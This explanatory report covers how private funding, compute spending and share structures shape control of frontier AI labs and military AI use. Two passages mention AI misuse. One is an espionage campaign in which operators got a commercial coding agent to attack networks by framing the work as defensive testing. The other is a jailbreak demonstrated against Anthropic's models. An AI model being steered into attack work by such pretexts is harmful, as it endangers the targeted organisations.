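# Private capital and the control of advanced AI and military capability

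## What private capital pays for and what control means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few organisations that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories. Most of their funding is private capital from companies, investors, lenders and stock markets, and only a little comes from state budgets. Armed forces now want the same models that office workers use to write code and summarise documents. A technology with clear military value has therefore developed largely outside the state, and companies, governments and critics disagree about who should control it.

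### What the money buys

Engineers build a frontier model by running enormous numbers of examples through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units arranged in layers, rather than by writing its rules by hand. Whenever the output is wrong, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections between units. Those strengths, stored as billions of numbers, are the model's weights. They are the whole product of the training, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

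A model is "closed-weight" if the laboratory keeps the weights on its own or rented servers and lets customers send in requests over the internet. It is "open-weight" if the laboratory publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

Training an AI model takes data, skilled people and compute, which is the processing power of the chips that train and run models. Pre-training, in which the model processes trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, uses the most compute. It takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and the main expense shifts from chips towards human labour. They then add an interface, filters and connections to other software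 to turn a model such as GPT-5 into a usable system such as ChatGPT. In early 2026, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Spending on compute continues after training ends, because running a trained model, which is called inference, also takes compute. Recent models use far more compute for inference because they generate long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to this extra compute at the time of use. This affects who has control, because a copy of the weights is worth much less to someone who has nowhere to run it. The owners of large data centres therefore hold something valuable even after a model is finished. Some laboratories own their chips, while others rent from hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest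 cloud data centres, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

The last basic term is dual-use, which Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, applies to technology suitable for both civilian and military purposes. Bowne calls AI the "quintessential" case. People also use the term for technology that serves both benign and harmful purposes. The civilian versions of older dual-use goods usually needed adapting for military use, but a frontier model may need no changes. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's ordinary commercial coding agent in a 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The operators presented the work to the model as defensive security testing, which involves the same task as an attack,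 finding holes in a network.

### Four kinds of control

Some of the disagreement in this debate comes from people using the word "control" loosely. A general who complains that a company controls the military's AI and a chief executive who complains that the government controls his company may both be right, because they are talking about different powers. The table separates four such powers.

| Kind of control | The question it answers | How its holder exercises it |
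| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | What does a laboratory train, and when? | Budgets, hiring, allocation of compute |
| Access | Who may use the model? | Accounts, contracts, licences, publishing the weights |
| Use | What may people do with it? | Terms of service, contract clauses, filters, law |
| Denial | Who can switch it off or withhold it? | Shutting down servers, cutting off compute, government orders |

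The power to decide who gets access to a model and the power to deny its use can belong to different parties. A cloud provider could stop a model by turning off its machines, even if it never had a say over who gets an account. Publishing a model's weights separates the powers in another way. The developer chose what to train, but it can no longer choose who runs the model, take it back, or do much about what people use it for.

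Anthropic's dealings with the US government in 2026 show several parties holding these powers at once. The company decided to train two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so it held control over development. Control over use was already in dispute. Anthropic had refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, as Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, recount, the Trump administration responded with a supply-chain risk designation, a government finding that bars a supplier from some or all defence work. ("The Pentagon" here is the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 also calls itself the Department of War.)

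Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. The department had control over denial, though it had neither trained the models nor paid for them. For the next few weeks the government also held much of the control over access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a second letter, on 26 June, allowed certain trusted partners to use the more specialised model again, and that international access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July.

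Amazon's part in the episode is a reason not to infer control from a list of shareholders, though one episode cannot settle how much influence investors have. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with compute, which might be expected to let it get its way in private. By Rozenshtein's account, Amazon was reportedly the partner that demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, and the demonstration led the administration to ask Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic refused, and the order followed. A tester who owned no shares in Anthropic could have done the same as Amazon.

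### From state-led to company-led technology

In the first decades of computing, the US government paid for much of the most advanced work. Federal money financed most of the country's early digital computers, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. In the 1950s the Air Force built SAGE, a computerised air-defence system, with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and IBM. The project led to real-time computing and core memory, which the computer industry adopted, and many of the engineers who trained on it later worked for the new computer companies. Later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the ARPANET, a network to link computers at its contractors' sites, and then for the protocols that join separate networks. The civilian internet grew out of this work with help from the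 National Science Foundation.

Several firms started AI research in the 1960s and scaled it back when they saw that commercial applications were many years away, but federal agencies kept funding it. DARPA made speech recognition a priority in the early 1970s, and the National Research Council dates its arrival on the market to the mid-1990s, a delay few investors would accept. Ideas also moved from industry to publicly funded research. IBM originated the relational database but held back from selling it because it competed with IBM's existing products, and a publicly funded project at Berkeley helped to revive it.

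Satellite navigation is the clearest case of a military invention passing into civilian life, and the four kinds of control were much less divided there. The Pentagon developed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own use. The government then offered the signal to the world free of charge, but deliberately made the public version less accurate than the military one. President Clinton (2000) announced the end of that practice in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, calling GPS "a global utility" and saying civilian users would be able to fix a position up to ten times more accurately. He also noted that the United States had shown it could deny the signal region by region when its security was threatened. One government therefore controlled development, access and denial, though users could mostly decide what to do with the signal.

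Other governments disliked depending on GPS, which Washington could switch off. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They expect governments to duplicate AI systems in the same way, and they think promises of continued supply are harder to believe for AI, because private firms own the models and owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

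American research funding was shifting from government to business long before anyone trained a frontier model. Federal spending on research and development peaked at 1.86% of national output in 1964 and has trended downward since, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D*. Business spending rose from 1.70% of output in 2012 to 2.59% in 2022. These figures cover every field, from drugs to aircraft. AI companies emerged when business already paid for most research and development, and did not cause the shift.

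Money has become a fairly dependable way to get better results in AI. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), recounts the technical history. As late as 2006, researchers found it very hard to train a neural network with more than two hidden layers. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained one with eight, and it clearly beat earlier systems at recognising images. Training networks with many layers is called "deep learning". The Toronto team thought its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are the graphics chips on which most AI runs).

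A company with enough money can buy more chips instead of waiting. Researchers later measured how models improve as developers put more compute into training, found that the rate was fairly predictable, and named the results scaling laws. University departments could not keep up with the growth in compute for long. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much compute to train as the largest of 2010.

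OpenAI's own history shows the pressure. It began in 2015, in the words of a headline by Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, with exactly the purpose the headline gives. In July 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. The announcement from OpenAI (2019) is frank about the reason: building ever more powerful systems "requires a lot of capital for computational power". The company considered covering its costs by making a product and decided against it, since that "would mean changing our focus". It would license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it and the exclusive supplier of cloud computing. (OpenAI did build a product, ChatGPT, a little over three years later.)

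The 2019 deal is a convenient starting point, though Google already owned DeepMind by then. The deal made one company both investor and supplier of compute, the same two roles Amazon has at Anthropic. By 2024 industry was producing 90% of notable AI models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this partly to companies having far more computing power than even the top research universities.

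Companies mostly develop AI for civilian customers first, and the military comes to them afterwards. Bowne contrasts this with earlier military technologies, which the federal government funded to meet security needs. The contrast holds for frontier models but not for the research behind them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Innovation Lightbulb* that decades of federally funded research advanced machine learning, neural networks and computer vision before companies turned them into products.

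### Two questions

This history leaves open whether private funding determines who controls advanced AI, and whether it moves military AI capability away from state funding.

The case that private capital controls advanced AI starts with development, where those who pay for the compute choose what to train and a government that only buys access is one customer among many. Segal adds in *The AI Balance of Power* that the laboratories also hold most of the knowledge about the models' strengths and weaknesses, which makes them "indispensable partners for states and powerful geopolitical actors in their own right". The order of 12 June is evidence against this view, because an agency that had put in no money used it to switch off two of the most advanced models in the world. Within the companies, investors buy a claim on profits, which may or may not come with control rights, meaning the power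 to appoint directors or make decisions.

Public money does not guarantee control either. The US military uses a command platform called the Maven Smart System in many of its targeting operations. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Toh and Mullins write that the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the armed forces.

The question about military funding is whether private money displaces state money that would otherwise have been spent on the same thing. A large gap between private and public spending does not establish this. The usual comparison is between roughly $3.3 billion of federal AI research funding in fiscal 2025 and more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, but the federal figure excludes defence, which is the relevant part here. Private money might also add to state spending without replacing any of it. CSIS describes public and private research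 spending in general as complements, with government money funding early ideas that companies later develop.

To show that company spending displaced state spending, one has to know what the state would have spent without it. The National Research Council warned of the same difficulty in its history of computing, where it could trace what federal money had influenced but could not show how the field would have developed without that money. Timing adds to the problem because, according to Toh and Mullins, the US government was increasingly outsourcing the development of military technology by the end of the 1970s and shedding much of its own capacity to build and maintain weapons. A fair test therefore has to separate what AI investors changed from the effects of a government retreat that began decades before they arrived.

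## How spending turns into frontier models, and who can afford it

Frontier AI companies spend heavily because their spending has so far attracted more investment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which investment paid for better infrastructure, the infrastructure produced more capable systems, and those systems attracted users and then further investment. The paper uses "AI supercomputer" to mean a single campus of AI chips that can train large models.

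### Once round the cycle

A laboratory has to spend money reserving chips and electricity before it knows what the resulting model will be able to do or how many people will pay for it. OpenAI is the easiest to follow because it has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the AI industry, converted these figures into H100-equivalents in its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. By that measure, OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later.

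OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Roughly half of the 2025 compute went to research and training, and the rest to inference for around a billion users. The final training run that produces a named model is a fairly small part of the cost. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments.

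The laboratory then sells inference, and the revenue pays for more chips. This part of the cycle has moved fastest at Anthropic. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its compute bill that quarter was about $3 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the third-quarter bill at nearly $10 billion. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million.

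Sales did not cover the earlier rounds. In December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from the news site The Information. Investors cover such losses because they expect the next round to be bigger.

### Where the cycle can break

A laboratory can misjudge demand in either direction. If it reserves too much compute and revenue comes in late, it still owes the rent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was referring to this risk in December 2025 when he said some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Most listeners took him to mean OpenAI's Sam Altman. By April 2026 OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

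Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, concludes instead that Altman was right and Anthropic had underestimated how fast demand would grow. Kim's view is supported by Anthropic's agreement to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI, and part of a second data centre for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium.

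The hyperscalers that build most of the data centres carry a bigger financial risk. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. The companies' combined forecast for the full year rose from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion in October. Not all of this spending is on AI. About a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter, for example, went to parts of the company other than its cloud division.

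For a long time, profits from these companies' other large businesses covered the construction, but that is becoming harder. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. A company with negative free cash flow has to run down its savings, borrow, or sell shares, so construction starts to depend on what lenders think of AI.

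Some of the commitments are also hard to reverse. Google has promised $924 billion of future purchases. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went to servers and networking equipment with a useful life of around six years, so unused equipment loses its value quickly. Meta is putting up only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, but it will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan". He expects the cloud division to reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue within five to ten years, and if he is roughly right, the cash shortage is temporary.

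A company with enough money may still be unable to get the computing capacity it wants. The price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft cut its forecast in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Electricity may be the tighter limit. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. In March 2025 the largest, Colossus, drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the trend continues, the largest in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any industrial site has ever needed. The researchers think companies could find the chips and the money for such a machine but would struggle most with the power. Companies can partly get around this problem by spreading one training run over several sites, as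 Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly done.

A break at any of these points would slow frontier AI development without stopping it. As Epoch AI points out, even flat spending would keep adding to the stock of chips for years, and a laboratory can train new models on the compute it already has.

### Who owns the compute

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that cost about $200 million. In March 2025 it was Colossus, a company-owned machine with about $7 billion worth of hardware. Across the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled, the private share of computing performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that public computing power grew by 1.8 times a year in that period, while private computing power grew by 2.7 times a year.

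The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and its coverage varies widely by company. It includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of Amazon's cloud division's and none of Apple's. Adding one large machine can visibly change the totals. The data are therefore unsuitable for ranking companies, and Pilz and colleagues decline to do so.

The shift from public to private is a safer finding. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the systems missing from the dataset are probably mostly private. If the dataset included public machines at twice the rate of private ones, a recorded split of 80% private and 20% public would correspond to a real split of about 89% and 11%. The label "private" is loose, though. It can include a company project that gets up to a quarter of its funding from a government, and public bodies can rent time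 on private machines.

Records of chip purchases are better for comparing companies. Epoch AI uses them to estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google leads with around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and three quarters of its share comes from chips it designed itself. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

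### Who uses it

Hardware ownership is a poor guide to who is building frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. Google owns a great deal, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include other laboratories. Meta uses much of its own compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's estimates of the total compute each laboratory used for research, training and inference in December 2025 are much closer together than the ownership figures.

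| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used (median estimate) | 90% range | Whose chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's |
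| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that these five laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The conclusion depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running yet. The median estimates for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the laboratories used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share is 51%. Most of the remaining compute probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, robotics, biology and recommendation systems.

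Compute alone does not put a company at the frontier. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but it was still spending heavily to catch up. Anthropic reached the frontier almost entirely on rented machines, though this leaves it dependent on Google, which trains competing models.

The compute that the leading laboratories do not yet use gives them room to grow, and they could fill it quickly. Epoch AI offers a deliberately simple illustration. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

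share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

It doubles to 40% in about 2.4 years, and after five years it stands at 84%.

This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and small changes in the growth rates change the result a lot. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, a little below the assumed tripling. At that rate, the two laboratories would need every AI chip in the world in less than four years if they kept quadrupling. If they slowed to tripling, they would hold only about 41% of world capacity after five years.

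Eventually the leading developers will run out of other people's compute to take over, and their own compute will then grow only as fast as the industry builds more. Epoch AI estimates that for their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the world would have to more than double its AI capital expenditure every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Only the very few organisations with enormous revenue or a hyperscaler's backing can keep up with this spending.

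### Why followers can catch up cheaply

Those are the costs of being at the frontier, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls every year because researchers find ways to get the same result from less compute. This is called algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a program to the same standard at recognising images took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

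For language models, the most careful recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then fitted a simple equation:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

*C* is a model's capability and *F* is the compute used to train it. The number *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Llama models, within which the developer kept the training method the same and varied the compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

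The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because the three families gave different values of *k*. In an earlier estimate from 231 language models, the requirement halves every 8.4 months, which is a little under a threefold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools that estimate with others. A threefold to sixfold improvement a year is a reasonable working range.

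These rates give a rough estimate of how long a lead money buys. Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present level in about 15 months, and if it improves threefold, in about 25. The follower gets there at a tenth of the original cost, but the leader has also been using the better algorithms, with ten times the compute, so it is still just as far ahead, and the frontier costs as much as ever. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues more generally that efficiency gives more people access to what the leaders could already do, while the biggest spenders still reach new capabilities first.

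The calculation assumes that both sides get the new algorithms at the same time. The gap is longer if the leader keeps them secret, and shorter if the follower can train on the leader's outputs. This technique, called distillation, is one reason open-weight models stay fairly close behind.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, a little over half. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each.

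That is a surprisingly small amount of compute for a company of Anthropic's size. At a third of the chips' peak speed, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents in the table could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about three days. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, also reports that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, other laboratories may need larger runs.

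Even if a frontier model takes little compute to train, researchers have to find the algorithms first, and that search accounts for some of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spends each quarter. They try many ideas at considerable scale, and most fail. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A follower who learns which idea worked can skip the failures, but the leader has to pay for them, which is probably the main reason the frontier stays expensive.

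Customers account for much of the rest. The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. This overstates algorithmic progress because it also reflects cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions, and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. Bills have not fallen because, as Axios notes, use has grown faster than costs have dropped. A follower that only wants to match last year's model for its own use has no such bill. It needs the method, enough chips for a short training run, and then enough chips to run the model for a limited number of users.

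Rules that identify powerful models by their training compute miss more of them as efficiency improves. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California bill on AI safety, it treated a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

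## Who directs a privately funded laboratory

Investors in a frontier laboratory can get three things. Nearly all get a claim on its profits. Some also get control rights, such as votes for directors or a veto over a merger. And some have leverage because they sell the laboratory something it needs, usually compute, and could set conditions or stop selling. Investors often have some of these without the others. Amazon, for example, owns about a seventh of Anthropic and has no vote in ordinary shareholder decisions, but Anthropic depends on Amazon for compute.

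Shareholders rarely run a company. They elect a board of directors, the board hires and fires the chief executive, and the chief executive decides which AI models to train and whom to sell them to. The most important control right is therefore the power to fill board seats, and founders have found several ways to keep it while owning a small part of the company.

### Founders with more votes than shares

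The usual method is to give the founder's shares extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder has 150 votes and the others have 85, so the founder holds 150/235, or about 64%, of the votes. For a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, the formula is:

share of votes = 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*)

The founder has a majority as soon as *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

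New investors dilute this majority slowly. The company in the example could issue almost 65 more one-vote shares before the founder lost the majority. The founder's own sales are riskier, because supervoting shares usually become ordinary shares when transferred. A founder who sold six of the fifteen would have 90 votes against the other shareholders' 91.

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta through supervoting shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle. He can choose the board, so he can also make the final decision on whether Meta publishes a model's weights or licenses the model to an army. Shareholders who disagree can sell their shares or go to court, but they cannot outvote him. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also has two classes of shares, which give Elon Musk substantial voting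 power.

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders of its own. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google's parent, Alphabet, controls DeepMind's budget and leadership. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each, which give them a little over half of Alphabet's votes and let them outvote all other shareholders. An investor who wants to influence DeepMind has to do so through Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

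Big investors have fought share structures that give founders extra votes for years, but they keep buying the shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ritter's data also show that since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control improves returns, because the founders with the best prospects are also the ones who can insist on keeping the votes.

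### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it no power to choose OpenAI's leaders. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors were supposed to put the company's mission ahead of investors' returns.

Under the contract, Microsoft would even lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over the years. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which left a good deal to the directors' judgement. In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed to define it instead as systems able to generate the maximum profits OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Under that definition, the board could not use the clause against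 Microsoft until OpenAI had systems that could earn Microsoft its full profit.

In November 2023 the directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who joined him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

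The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but if they had held firm they might have been left running a laboratory with no staff. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the machines to run it, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people. It is hard to say how much of the reversal was due to Microsoft. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many were waiting to sell shares at a high price. Still, their threat to leave would have been much weaker without an employer that had the compute ready.

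Fortune (2026) reports that former directors have since testified that Altman misled them. It also describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that people appointed to guard a company's mission harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors moved to end sales in Israeli settlements. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who continued the sales. Similarly, the attempt by OpenAI's directors to restrain Altman left him with a friendlier board.

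After that, investors pressed for a different legal structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, disclosed in 2025 that it could cut its planned investment in OpenAI from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of the year. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Microsoft received about 27% of the shares, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%.

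In the restructuring, investors got conventional shares in place of a capped return, but the non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint and remove OpenAI's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had secured that right in an agreement with the company, so the largest shareholder still cannot choose the board. The legal scholar Jesse Fried argues that the restructuring leaves the underlying problem unsolved, according to Fortune.

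The October deal also changed the AGI clause. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, so the board could no longer end Microsoft's rights by itself. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until the panel verified such a declaration. It gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts in return for OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

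On 27 April 2026 the companies rewrote the terms again. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI can now sell its technology through Microsoft's competitors, and no declaration by OpenAI's board or a panel can end Microsoft's licence early. Each company has less power to harm the other than it had in 2019.

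### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to try to keep investors from controlling its board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors. At first they could elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

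The trustees choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. At the time of the listing there were four of them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence

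Two of the four trustees have ties to defence policy, and none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The fifth seat is empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, gave it up in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests he acted improperly, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company is less independent than one who would not.

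*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust affects models through the directors it picks and the advice it gives. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post on the company's pre-listing charter, Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

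The trust has not always used its power to fill a majority of the board's seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. For about five months, the board had three trust directors and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties.

Outsiders have argued for years about who can override the trust. The original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance presented this provision as a "failsafe" to protect stockholders, while *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited it as a reason to doubt that the trust could ever defy investors. loops found no such override in the charter and concluded that it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time.

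On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed that agreement with its application to list on the stock market. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, insiders are now best placed to override the trust, and the old worry about outside investors matters less. The trust would also be a weaker check on the founders than its four board seats suggest.

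### Anthropic's shares after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, which separate profits from votes almost completely.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
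| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

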